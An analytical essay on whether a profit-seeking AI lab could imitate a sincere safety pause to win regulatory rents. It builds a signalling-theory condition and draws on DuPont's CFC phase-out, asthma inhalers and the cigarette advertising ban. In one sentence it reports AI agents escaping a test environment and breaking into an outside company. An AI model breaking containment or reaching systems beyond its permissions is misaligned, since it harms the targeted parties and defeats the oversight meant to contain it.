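# Whether regulatory rents could make a cynical AI lab imitate a sincere pause

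## What a pause is meant to prove, and why critics doubt it

In AI policy debates, a company pauses when it halts or delays training new AI models, using them internally or releasing them, and presents this as a safety measure. Some people who worry about AI hope that a pause by a leading company would both buy time and show that the company believes its own warnings. Outsiders might reason that it would be unlikely to give up money and lose ground to its rivals otherwise. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a motive because someone without that motive would lose by doing it.

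Critics reply that the companies most likely to pause are also asking for regulation that could protect them from competition. If a pause helps bring about that protection, a company indifferent to the danger might pause too, as an investment. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, agreed.

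### Where a lab can stop

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. It develops a new model in four overlapping stages. In pretraining, the longest and most general stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text and other data. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers and completed tasks), makes the model useful as an assistant or as an agent that acts on its own. Staff then use the model internally, increasingly to write code and run experiments for its successor. Finally, the lab releases the model to customers.

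In 2026, labs stopped at each of these points. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. OpenAI paused some of its later training for two weeks after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman describes the incident in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic held back the release of its Mythos model from February to June, by Amodei's account in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

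These pauses differ a good deal in how much an outsider can see. Customers notice when a promised model fails to arrive, but a postponed training run is harder to observe. Tech Trenches points out about the November delay that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining begins.

A licensing regime would give the government some control over these decisions by requiring companies to get permission to train or release the most capable models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a version modeled on aviation safety. Systems above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory outside testing, and the government could block the release of any it judged too dangerous. By November, his proposals also let the government block training and internal use, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).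 American policy in June was much weaker. The Internet Governance Project describes an executive order that offered developers a voluntary federal review, lasting up to 30 days, before they shared a model with outside partners.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

A company may welcome rules that can stop it from selling its product if those rules also keep out competitors. The classic explanation comes from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation works mainly to the industry's advantage. Stigler asked why a powerful industry would seek rules from the government when it could seek cash. He reasoned that cash attracts new companies that claim a share of it, while control over entry keeps the gains with existing companies. He therefore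 expected every industry with enough political power to seek such control.

Trucking was one of Stigler's examples. A company needed a federal certificate to carry freight for the public between American states. Businesses filed more than 5,000 applications a year in the period just before he wrote, and the amount of freight grew immensely over the decades, yet the number of licensed carriers steadily fell. A carrier that already held a certificate had more work to compete for and fewer rivals. Any extra profit it earned as a result was a regulatory rent, which is profit a company would not earn without a rule that keeps competitors out or raises their costs.

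Stigler did not think such rents came automatically. Licensed hauliers could buy more trucks and compete their profits away. He thought they also needed control over prices to earn more than a normal return. A handful of licensed AI labs might likewise compete away their profits if they kept undercutting one another. Politics also spreads the gains among companies. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. A market leader that asks for regulation therefore can't be sure it will be the one to profit.

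Stigler's thesis is contested. His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which is now associated with it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay in ProMarket argues that Stigler overclaims by writing "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version of the thesis, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which rules that on balance improve health or safety can still favour large companies. Drug makers in the United States must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but many smaller banks left the business because of the cost of complying.

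Peltzman's version seems more useful for thinking about AI, because under it a licensing law could both reduce a real danger and enrich the leading labs. A lab that wanted safety and a lab that wanted the rents would then lobby for the same bill, and nobody could tell the two labs apart by reading the bill.

### Two types of lab

Suppose that frontier labs come in two types. A sincere lab would give up some profit to reduce the danger from AI, even if it gained nothing in return. A strategic, or cynical, lab pauses only if it expects to profit. Outsiders cannot directly observe which type a lab is. Both types can publish the same warnings, since doing so requires little sacrifice, and endorse the same law.

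Outsiders can't identify a strategic lab by its profit, because a sincere lab may also benefit from licensing and be glad of the money. The two differ in how they would behave if there were no money to be made, which outsiders can rarely observe.

The two types are a simplification that isolates one feature of a company, whether its decision-makers care enough about safety to accept a loss for it. A real lab has founders, investors, researchers and salespeople, who want different things and whose influence changes over time. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and Anthropic gained new owners when its shares began trading in November. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment,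 sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances.

### The pause as an alarm

The most vivid statement of the hopeful view of a pause is a piece of fiction. In spring 2026 a contributor to an online forum published an invented news report in which Anthropic indefinitely stops training new models but keeps selling its existing ones. In the story, the decision cuts the company's value by roughly $150 billion to $250 billion. Technology shares fall, a fringe bill in Congress gains sponsors, and five governments call for emergency negotiations. An invented analyst says people are looking for a publicity stunt but can't see how it would make financial sense. The contributor was responding to the common argument that a lab pausing alone would achieve nothing because less careful rivals would carry on.

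The story also has a sceptic, who suspects that Anthropic will pause, lobby for rules that take years to navigate, and so secure its lead. The narrator does not answer him directly, remarking only that the pause is upending AI policy whether it is sincere or a ploy. By the end, though, the narrator has decided that a $200 billion loss is a warning rather than a publicity stunt.

A fictional reaction is no evidence of how governments or markets would behave, and forum readers made this objection. Some found the diplomatic response implausibly fast. Others noted that the fictional Anthropic offers almost no evidence, only a short statement that its safety techniques are not yet adequate. One of them wrote that in real life he would attribute such a pause to irrationality. On this view, a lab persuades people by showing them something frightening that other experts can check.

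That objection limits when a lab's losses are needed as proof of its sincerity. If a lab could publish findings that convinced its rivals' researchers, nobody would need to infer its beliefs from its losses. The losses matter as proof when the evidence is ambiguous or the lab cannot safely release it. Both conditions seem likely to hold for at least some of the dangers in question, since a full account of how a model behaves dangerously might help someone else build a dangerous model.

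### The pause as a bid for protection

The best-known proponent of the opposite view is David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). The following August he attacked the idea of a testing agency as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would have to wait in line for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

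David Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay by telling the labs to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow it down without anyone's permission. He said that doing so without asking for anything would earn them goodwill for the next conversation about regulation. But if they made their preferred rules a condition of slowing down, he said, everyone would know that they had been after regulatory capture all along.

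This comes close to proposing a test of sincerity, but Sacks undermines it in the same post. He argues that some slowing down is "simply good business", because labs face heavy liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack and customers already punish unpredictable models. If he is right, a lab could slow down without conditions and still be protecting its profits. The test could also miss a lab that expects a pause to shift opinion towards licensing, since the lab could announce the pause without mentioning licensing and lobby for it a month later.

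Erick Erickson, a syndicated columnist, supplies the economics in Townhall. Audits are a fixed cost, he argues, which a large company absorbs and a start-up cannot, whereas legal liability grows with what a product does and would therefore fall on the leaders. For labs that have never made an annual profit, a barrier that taxpayers build and staff is the cheapest advantage on offer. (Erickson discloses that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of the column at his request. This makes for a good joke, but it adds no independent support.)

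The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, from October 2026, points to a different gain, lower spending on training. Frontier labs spend vast sums on it largely because their rivals do. If they all agreed to slow down, each could spend less without fear that a rival would overtake it. They would keep that saving even if the rules shut out no newcomers, so it is a cartel's profit more than a licence-holder's. The magazine grants that Amodei may have "some benevolent intentions", and likens the situation to bootleggers and Baptists, the old American pairing of preachers who wanted liquor sales banned and smugglers who got rich from the ban.

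These arguments show that the leading labs could have an incentive to call for restraint, but not that any of them acted on it. Erickson stresses that some of Anthropic's investors also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation, but people who had feared AI from the start might well have put money into both. The evidence can't distinguish a sincere lab from a cynical one.

Amodei's September essay acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He had responded at more length in an August post on X, writing that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. His example was SB 53, a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. This is a fair reply for small start-ups, but a weaker one for a challenger that means to reach the frontier, because it must cross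 the threshold at some point and take on the full burden.

Even proof of good faith would not satisfy some critics. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, but his objection to letting the industry police itself applies even if Amodei is sincere.

For those who care about motive, the events of 2026 don't settle the matter, because no lab has done what the fictional Anthropic did. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while maintaining that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The employees who signed the summer's petition went further and said that competitive pressure prevents any lab from easing off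 alone. If they are right, a sacrifice large enough to convince a sceptic may also be large enough to put the lab out of the race. That leaves open whether a lab could pause in a way that keeps it in the race but that a cynical lab would refuse to copy.

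## The condition under which a pause separates sincere from strategic labs

Whether a cynical lab would copy a pause depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so. Economists have a standard way to analyze this, which began with Michael Spence's work on job applicants. He asked how an employer who cannot see an applicant's ability might infer it from something the applicant has paid for.

### Spence's job applicants

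Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagines two groups of workers. Members of one group each produce 1 unit of value for an employer, and members of the other each produce 2. Education in this example teaches them nothing useful, but an amount y of it takes money and effort worth y from a less productive worker and y/2 from a more productive one.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y*, and 1 to everyone else. Workers will get either no education or exactly y*, because studying past y* or stopping short of it earns nothing extra. A less productive worker keeps 2 − y* with the education, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 will therefore be met by all the more productive workers and none of the others. At 1.5, for instance, studying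 would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, compared with 1 for not studying.

The employer who expects educated workers to be more productive is then right, although education contributed nothing to their work. The sorting depends on the less productive workers finding education too expensive. If the employer lowered the requirement to 0.8, they would study too, and the employer would pay 2 to people who produce 1.

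The survey *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) calls an outcome separating if each type sends a different signal, and pooling if all types send the same one. Between these extremes, an outcome can be partly separating. For AI labs, that would mean sincere labs pause and strategic labs sometimes do.

Spence also shows how sorting can fail. If education costs both groups the same, and they want the same things from it, they will make the same choice and the employer will learn nothing. Sorting can also fail if education is available only in large increments. If workers can get only one unit or three, one is too little to deter the less productive and three is more than anyone would find worthwhile. A lab could face a similar problem if its only practical options are to postpone a launch by a few weeks or skip a whole generation of models.

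Employers can keep requiring education that reveals nothing about workers. Suppose half the workers are less productive, and the employer pays the average wage of 1.5 to those who reach the required level of education and 1 to the rest. If the requirement is below 0.5, everyone studies to avoid the lower wage. Similarly, every frontier lab might wait two weeks before using a new model because outsiders distrusted labs that didn't. The wait might be good practice, but it would not be evidence of any lab's motives.

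### A lobbyist who might be bluffing

Lobbying is a closer parallel, because a lab that pauses for the rent hopes to influence a government. *Lobbying and asymmetric information* (Potters and van Winden, 1992) models an interest group that knows something a policymaker doesn't and might lie about it. When the two sides' interests partly conflict, lobbying can inform the policymaker only if sending a message costs the group something. The group must also, roughly, have more to gain from persuading the policymaker when its claim is true. The policymaker then learns from this particular group's willingness to pay to send a message, not from the message's wording.

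The same economists later turned the model into a laboratory game. In Potters and van Winden (2000), *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment*, a sender sees whether a disk is white or black. A receiver knows only that white is twice as likely as black, and has to choose between two actions. The sender always prefers the same action, but the receiver benefits from it only if the disk is black. In one version, persuading the receiver is worth 2 guilders to the sender if the disk is white and 6 guilders if it is black.

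If the receiver believed every message, both senders would pay a price below 2 guilders to send one, and neither would pay a price above 6. Only the sender with the black disk would pay a price between those two stakes, so a price in that range would separate the honest messages from the bluffs.

The experiment used lower prices, 0.5 guilders in one version and 1.5 in another, so bluffing could pay. Theory predicted that senders with a black disk would always send a message and that a quarter of those with a white disk would bluff. In practice the players, 142 students and 30 public affairs professionals, bluffed much more often than that, in 54 percent of cases at the low price and 37 percent at the high one. Receivers seem to have understood that price mattered. They took the sender's preferred action after 27 percent of the cheap messages and 52 percent of the expensive ones. Lobbyists'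 professional associations tell them never to misinform anyone, but the professionals bluffed about as often as the students. (A boardroom with billions at stake may of course behave differently from people playing for guilders.)

A price between the two stakes makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Potters and van Winden had found that, at intermediate prices, both separating and pooling outcomes are possible when the policymaker already leans towards what the group wants. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that a partly separating outcome is possible too. Which outcome occurs also depends on what the players expect of one another.

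### The condition for a pause

A lab compares four amounts of money. The first is the cost of the pause, C, which is the profit and competitive lead the lab loses, minus whatever the pause earns in ordinary business. David Sacks's remark that slowing down is partly good business implies that C is smaller than it looks.

The expected rent, R, is the additional regulatory rent a lab expects to gain by pausing. Suppose licensing would be worth $100 billion to a lab, and a pause would raise the chance of licensing from 20 to 30 percent. R is then $10 billion. If licensing were certain to pass anyway, R would be zero, however much the lab later profited from it. R depends on what the lab expects when it decides whether to pause, since an unforeseen windfall can't have motivated the decision.

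The safety value, V, is the most a sincere lab would pay for the reduction in danger alone. The affordability limit, B, is the cost of the most expensive pause a lab can bear and still remain a frontier lab. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) gives the reason for this limit, which is that expensive signals might be incompatible with competitive success.

Assume for now that C, R and B are the same for both types of lab. A strategic lab cares only about the money, so it pauses if R exceeds C and stays out if C exceeds R. A sincere lab counts the same money and adds the safety value, so it will pause as long as C is at most R + V. Spence mentions a similar case in a footnote, where he says that someone who enjoys education for its own sake in effect pays less for it. Neither type can go through with a pause that costs more than B. A pause therefore separates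 the two types if

R < C ≤ R + V, and C ≤ B.

To separate sincere labs from strategic ones, a pause must cost more than the regulatory rent, or a strategic lab would copy it. It must cost no more than the rent plus the value a sincere lab places on safety, or a sincere lab wouldn't want it. The lab must also be able to survive the pause.

R appears at both ends of this range. If the expected rent rises by $1 billion, both strategic and sincere labs will accept a pause that costs $1 billion more. The range of convincing pauses moves up, and without the limit its width would not change. Critics therefore need to show more than that labs stand to gain enormously from regulation. If both kinds of lab face equal costs, a bigger rent only means that a sincere lab needs a more expensive pause to prove its sincerity.

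The critics' argument succeeds when the lab can't afford that more expensive pause. This happens when R is at least B, because a strategic lab would then at least break even on every pause a lab could survive.

### An example in billions

Take some invented numbers. The expected rent is $10 billion, the safety value is $20 billion and the affordability limit is $40 billion.

If a pause costs $5 billion, a strategic lab comes out $5 billion ahead, so both types pause and outsiders learn nothing about motives. If it costs $20 billion, a strategic lab would lose $10 billion and does not pause. A sincere lab loses the same $10 billion but values the reduction in danger at $20 billion, so it pauses alone. At $35 billion, the net loss of $25 billion exceeds the $20 billion value a sincere lab places on reducing the danger, so neither type pauses. A pause therefore separates the two types only if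 it costs more than $10 billion and no more than $30 billion.

If a pause costs $25 billion, near the upper end of that range, outsiders could correctly conclude that the lab cares about safety, because a purely commercial lab would have lost $15 billion by pausing. But the lab values the safety at only $20 billion, so a critic could also correctly say that it wouldn't have paused without the prospect of regulation.

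Now let the expected rent be $50 billion. A sincere lab would be willing to pay up to $70 billion for a pause, but it can't spend more than $40 billion. At that price a strategic lab still makes a profit of $10 billion, so no affordable pause separates the two. The range closes gradually as the rent grows:

| Expected rent, R | Costs at which only a sincere lab would want to pause | The part of that range a lab can afford |
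|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10–30 billion | $10–30 billion |
| $20 billion | $20–40 billion | $20–40 billion |
| $30 billion | $30–50 billion | $30–40 billion |
| $40 billion | $40–60 billion | none |
| $50 billion | $50–70 billion | none |

We can therefore infer little about a lab's sincerity from the cost of its pause unless we also know the rent it could gain. A pause costing $12 billion is good evidence of sincerity if the rent is $10 billion, but even a pause costing $40 billion is no evidence if the rent is $50 billion.

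This also means that two people who agree about a lab's character can disagree about what its pause shows. Suppose the lab gives up $20 billion. That should be evidence of sincerity to someone who thinks it expected a rent of $10 billion, but not to someone who thinks it expected $50 billion. To convince them both, the lab would need a pause costing more than $50 billion, which would leave it unable to compete.

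### When there is no longer pause to choose

The condition identifies pauses that could separate the two types of lab, but it doesn't explain why a lab would choose one of them. Sobel points out that signalling models typically allow many outcomes, and that pooling can persist if outsiders respond badly to anything unusual. For example, sincere and strategic labs might both settle on a token pause costing $2 billion. If outsiders gave no extra credit for a longer pause, a sincere lab could not prove its sincerity by pausing longer.

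Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, asked which outcomes would survive if outsiders interpreted unexpected signals more sensibly, by attributing each one to whichever type had the most reason to send it.

Under this rule, pooling on a short pause breaks down. Suppose both types of lab pause for a month. A sincere lab values the extra safety of another week, so it is more willing to extend its pause than a strategic lab is. Outsiders who see an extension should therefore conclude that the lab is sincere, which makes extending worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to any pause that a lab could extend. Cho and Sobel proved that, under their assumptions, different types can pool only on the largest signal available, and that they don't pool at all if sufficiently burdensome signals exist.

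The largest signal a lab can send is a pause that costs B, the most it can bear. If B is $40 billion and the expected rent is $50 billion, a strategic lab would rather pause up to that limit than reveal itself by not pausing, provided that it still collects the full rent. (If suspicious outsiders reduce the rent, it may pause only some of the time.) When the full rent is available, both types would spend up to the limit on pausing, and outsiders would still be unable to tell them apart. The public might still be safer, because the strategic labs would have paused too.

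Cho and Sobel's argument requires the sincere lab always to be more willing than the strategic one to extend a pause, which economists call the single-crossing condition. This seems reasonable if each additional month makes people safer, but it fails if nearly all the benefit comes from the initial announcement, perhaps because the pause is meant to raise the alarm. Both types would then lose the same amount from an extra month and gain nothing more. In *Selecting a pooling equilibrium in a signaling game with a bounded set*, Ropero studies games in which signals have a maximum or take little to send. He finds that once he relaxes the single-crossing condition, the usual rules for interpreting unexpected signals can't eliminate any of the pooling outcomes. A pause whose whole value lies in the announcement may therefore be a poor way to prove sincerity, even when the payoff calculations suggest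 it should work.

### When the pause costs one lab less

Sincere and strategic labs often lose different amounts by pausing, although it is convenient to assume they lose the same. A strategic lab that has already fallen behind loses less by delaying its next model, because the model would have won fewer customers. A strategic lab that announces a halt and secretly keeps working loses even less. Rosenstock calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how easily a company can send the signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show.

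In the earlier example, the rent was $10 billion. If a strategic lab loses only 40 cents for every dollar that the same pause costs a sincere lab, a pause that costs the sincere lab $20 billion would cost the strategic lab $8 billion. That is less than the rent, so the strategic lab copies it. To deter the strategic lab, the sincere lab has to choose a pause that costs it more than $25 billion. It still won't pay more than $30 billion, so the range of convincing pauses shrinks to a quarter of its former width. If the strategic lab's cost fell to a third of the sincere lab's, the range would vanish.

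A lower cost for the strategic lab also means that a large enough rent alone lets it match any pause the sincere lab is willing to make, even if neither lab has a budget limit. If the strategic lab pays 40 cents for every dollar the sincere lab pays, each extra $1 billion of rent lets it match a pause that costs the sincere lab $2.5 billion more. The same $1 billion raises the most that the sincere lab is willing to pay by only $1 billion. With a safety value of $20 billion, the strategic lab can match any pause the sincere lab would make once the rent reaches about $13 billion. If it paid 80 cents on the dollar, the rent would have to reach $80 billion. The critics' argument from large rents is therefore much stronger if they can also show that a cynical lab would pay less than a sincere one for the same pause.

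A sincere lab can address the problem of secret work by choosing a pause that is hard to fake. If it only delays a release, its staff could still use the finished model to build the next one, so a strategic lab could copy that pause while losing little. A halt in training that outside inspectors could check would force an imitator to accept more of the losses of a real pause.

A lab's position in the race is harder to correct for. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some kinds of job but not others, because signaling costs may correlate with one ability and not another. If the labs that lose little by pausing are mainly those already behind, a pause may show that a lab is behind without showing whether it is sincere. Outsiders would need to know how well the lab was doing before it paused.

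A pause could also cost the sincere lab less than the strategic one. Perhaps the sincere lab has hired people who worry about AI and would stay through a long pause, while a strategic lab's best researchers would leave for a rival. This is conjecture, but it would make separation easier, just as Spence's productive workers find education less of a burden. In the case with a rent of $50 billion and a limit of $40 billion, no pause worked. If the strategic lab instead loses $1.50 for every dollar the sincere lab loses, a pause that costs the sincere lab $30 billion would cost the strategic lab $45 billion, which is less than the rent but more than the strategic lab could lose and survive.

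### When the sincere lab gives up the rent

A sincere lab might not want the regulatory rent. Its leaders might think it improper to profit from a law they had campaigned for and privately decide to give the proceeds away, while a strategic lab that copied the pause would keep them.

In that case the sincere lab pauses only if C is at most V, while the strategic lab still stays out only if C exceeds R. A pause can meet both conditions only if V exceeds R. With a rent of $10 billion and a safety value of $20 billion, pauses costing between $10 billion and $20 billion still separate the two labs, which is half the original range. If the rent rises to $25 billion, no pause separates them, even though the lab could afford one costing $40 billion.

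With the same $25 billion rent, a sincere lab that was happy to take the money could separate itself from a cynical one with a pause costing anywhere from just over $25 billion up to the $40 billion limit. The expected rent would help pay for a pause long enough to deter a cynic. Private scruples about profiting from regulation therefore make it harder for a lab to prove that it is sincere.

Some of the disagreement over pauses may come from different assumptions about whether a sincere company can welcome the profit from its own pause. People who assume it can't are right that a large rent can stop a pause from proving sincerity, even with equal costs and no affordability limit. If a sincere company can welcome the profit, that conclusion requires either an affordability limit or a pause that costs the cynical company less.

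If a pausing lab also gave up the regulatory rent publicly and permanently, a strategic lab could fully imitate it only by giving up the rent too. The strategic lab would then have no reason to pause, even briefly.

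## Companies in other industries that gave something up and gained from the rule that followed

Critics who suspect that a lab might pause to get a licence can point to companies that seem to have done something similar. The best known is DuPont, the American chemical manufacturer, which promised in 1988 to stop making the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer and later sold replacements for them.

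### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a threat to health, but for the next decade it led the industry's opposition to further controls.

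DuPont changed its position in 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica, and backed an international limit on CFCs. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

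DuPont sacrificed little. Smith (1998), a former management consultant who analysed the ethics of DuPont's strategy, describes CFCs as a $600 million business that brought in 2 percent of the company's sales. After-tax profit in the early 1980s was about 3 percent of revenue, which would come to less than $20 million a year. American shoppers had stopped buying CFC aerosols in the 1970s, and the industry still had more factories than it needed. DuPont was also still making CFCs in 1995, in much smaller amounts, and said that the US government had asked it to continue.

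*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected CFC substitutes to be a better business than CFCs. Forecasts put the price of substitutes at five to ten times that of the most common CFCs, and few companies could compete because making them took difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars. But customers would not buy substitutes while the cheaper CFCs remained on sale, and only governments could take CFCs off the market. An international rule would also spare DuPont a repeat of the American aerosol ban, after which US producers lost about a fifth of the world market while European producers kept selling. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later explained in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that chemical companies earn their profits when a product is new and again when it is being phased out.

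(In a popular version of this story, DuPont wanted a ban because its CFC patents were running out. Smith's chronology has them expiring in the 1940s.)

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, thinks the profit story gets the order of events wrong. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), he says that DuPont had dropped its research on substitutes by about 1980, and that American producers "screamed bloody murder" about the 50 percent cut throughout the negotiations. The advances that made substitutes practical came after March 1988. On his account, DuPont announced the phase-out in a panic over the science. He traces the rumour of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article that drew on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. Maxwell appears to have co-written that article, although according to the 1997 paper DuPont had made only limited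 progress on substitutes.

Patent records support Parson on this point. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely substitutes. The count was flat before 1987 and then climbed gradually. If companies had been hiding finished inventions until the treaty was secure, the count should have jumped straight afterwards, because each company would have rushed to file before its rivals. On the other side, Dialogue Earth stresses that in 1980 DuPont patented a way of making the leading substitute, and that it applied for more than 20 related patents around the time of the treaty.

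A company doesn't need a finished product to expect an advantage, though. DuPont had the chemists and the money, and it could have supported a limit because it expected to develop substitutes before its competitors did. Dugoua's evidence counts only against the claim that DuPont already had them.

The timing counts more heavily against reading the 1988 announcement as an investment. Only the additional profit DuPont expected from making the announcement could have tempted it, and by then the treaty had already guaranteed a shortage of CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that producers could gain $7.2 billion as the forced cuts drove up prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. That money would go to companies that kept making CFCs under the quotas. The Federal Trade Commission noted that existing American producers were to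 receive all the production permits. A company that left early would therefore forgo its share.

DuPont's 1988 announcement could still have been profitable if it persuaded governments to go further, and in 1990 they did agree to end production by 2000. But Maxwell and Briscoe place the critical moment in 1986 and think the 1988 decision only sped up a change already under way. In 1986 DuPont said only that it would accept a limit, which required it to give up nothing. By the time it made a sacrifice, much of the rule was already in place.

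Evidence from inside the company is mixed. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Yet the vice-president for external affairs was urging his colleagues to announce first and take most of the public credit. Less than three weeks earlier, DuPont's chairman had written to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Greenpeace quotes his letter in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study. Such an abrupt reversal fits the panic Parson describes better than a long-laid plan.

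DuPont also gained less than it might have. It held CFC prices down after the treaty to keep customers for the substitutes, Smith reports, and it invested more than $500 million in developing them. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a DuPont product. The EPA wanted to recover the producers' windfall through fees or auctions, but Congress's auditors warned that the courts might strike down such a scheme (Hembra 1989, *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*). Congress then taxed the chemicals, raising $360 million in 1990 and over $1 billion in 1994, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. Congress also restricted some of the substitutes, including the most widely used one.

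Profit seems a good explanation of why DuPont stopped fighting regulation in 1986, but a poorer one of why it moved so suddenly in 1988.

### Asthma inhalers

The ban on CFCs produced a clearer windfall twenty years later, in medicine. Asthma inhalers used CFCs to push the drug into the lungs, and the Montreal Protocol exempted them until alternatives were available. *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* records that 3M launched an American inhaler with a different propellant, HFA, in 1996, and that GlaxoSmithKline followed in 2001. Both contained albuterol, the standard drug for opening the airways during an attack. In 2005 the Food and Drug Administration announced that CFC albuterol inhalers had to leave the market by the end of 2008. Patients could buy the old inhalers as cheap generics, but the new ones came only as patented brands.

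Some manufacturers stopped making CFC inhalers before they had to. Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that CFC-free inhalers could cost up to three times as much, and that other manufacturers were reluctant to commit to the switch while the cheaper kind was still available. Their reluctance makes sense, because a company that withdrew its CFC inhaler alone would have lost patients to the generics until the ban removed them.

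In *The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban*, Jena, Ho and colleagues (2015) examined the insurance claims of about 147,000 people with asthma. The average out-of-pocket cost of an albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 immediately after the ban, then fell to $21 by the end of 2010. Patients used slightly fewer inhalers as a result, but Jena and colleagues found no effect on asthma-related hospital admissions. Everyone in the sample had private insurance, and people without it faced larger increases.

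The editors of the journal that published the study compared full prices, which they said rose from about $13 for a generic inhaler to more than $50. OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015) quotes their view that any ecological benefit of the ban remained unclear, while the benefit to the industry was undeniable.

This is good evidence that an environmental rule can create a large rent, although what patients pay is only a rough guide to profit because the new inhalers cost money to develop. It is weak evidence about motive because the companies that gained most didn't have to make a convincing sacrifice to get the rule. The United States had agreed to end CFC production years before any company had an HFA inhaler to sell there, and these companies gave up an old product they had already replaced.

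### Cigarette commercials

In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the American tobacco industry, told the Senate that the companies would take their advertisements off television and radio by September 1970 if Congress exempted the agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead passed a ban, which took effect on 2 January 1971. Doron argues in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* that the companies gained a great deal from the ban.

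Six companies sold more than 99 percent of the country's cigarettes. Their commercials mostly moved smokers from one brand to another, so much of the spending cancelled out, but a company that stopped alone would have lost customers to the other five. The Fairness Doctrine, a broadcasting rule, gave them a second reason to leave the air together. It required stations that ran cigarette commercials to give free airtime, worth about $50 million a year, to anti-smoking messages. While those messages ran, from 1968 to 1970, cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6 percent a year. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to broadcast the messages.

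In 1968, the stockbrokers Smith, Barney calculated that an advertising ban that year would have raised earnings per share by roughly 25 percent at R. J. Reynolds and over 60 percent at two of the smaller companies. When a ban did take effect, the industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and newcomers lost the easiest way to introduce a brand nationwide.

The cigarette companies therefore probably saved more than they lost by giving up advertising. DuPont gave up some sales in the hope of better ones, but the cigarette companies stood to make money as soon as they all stopped advertising. An antitrust exemption allowing them to agree to stop would have been enough. The American Conservative suspects that AI labs would like the same kind of bargain, in which they agree to spend less on training.

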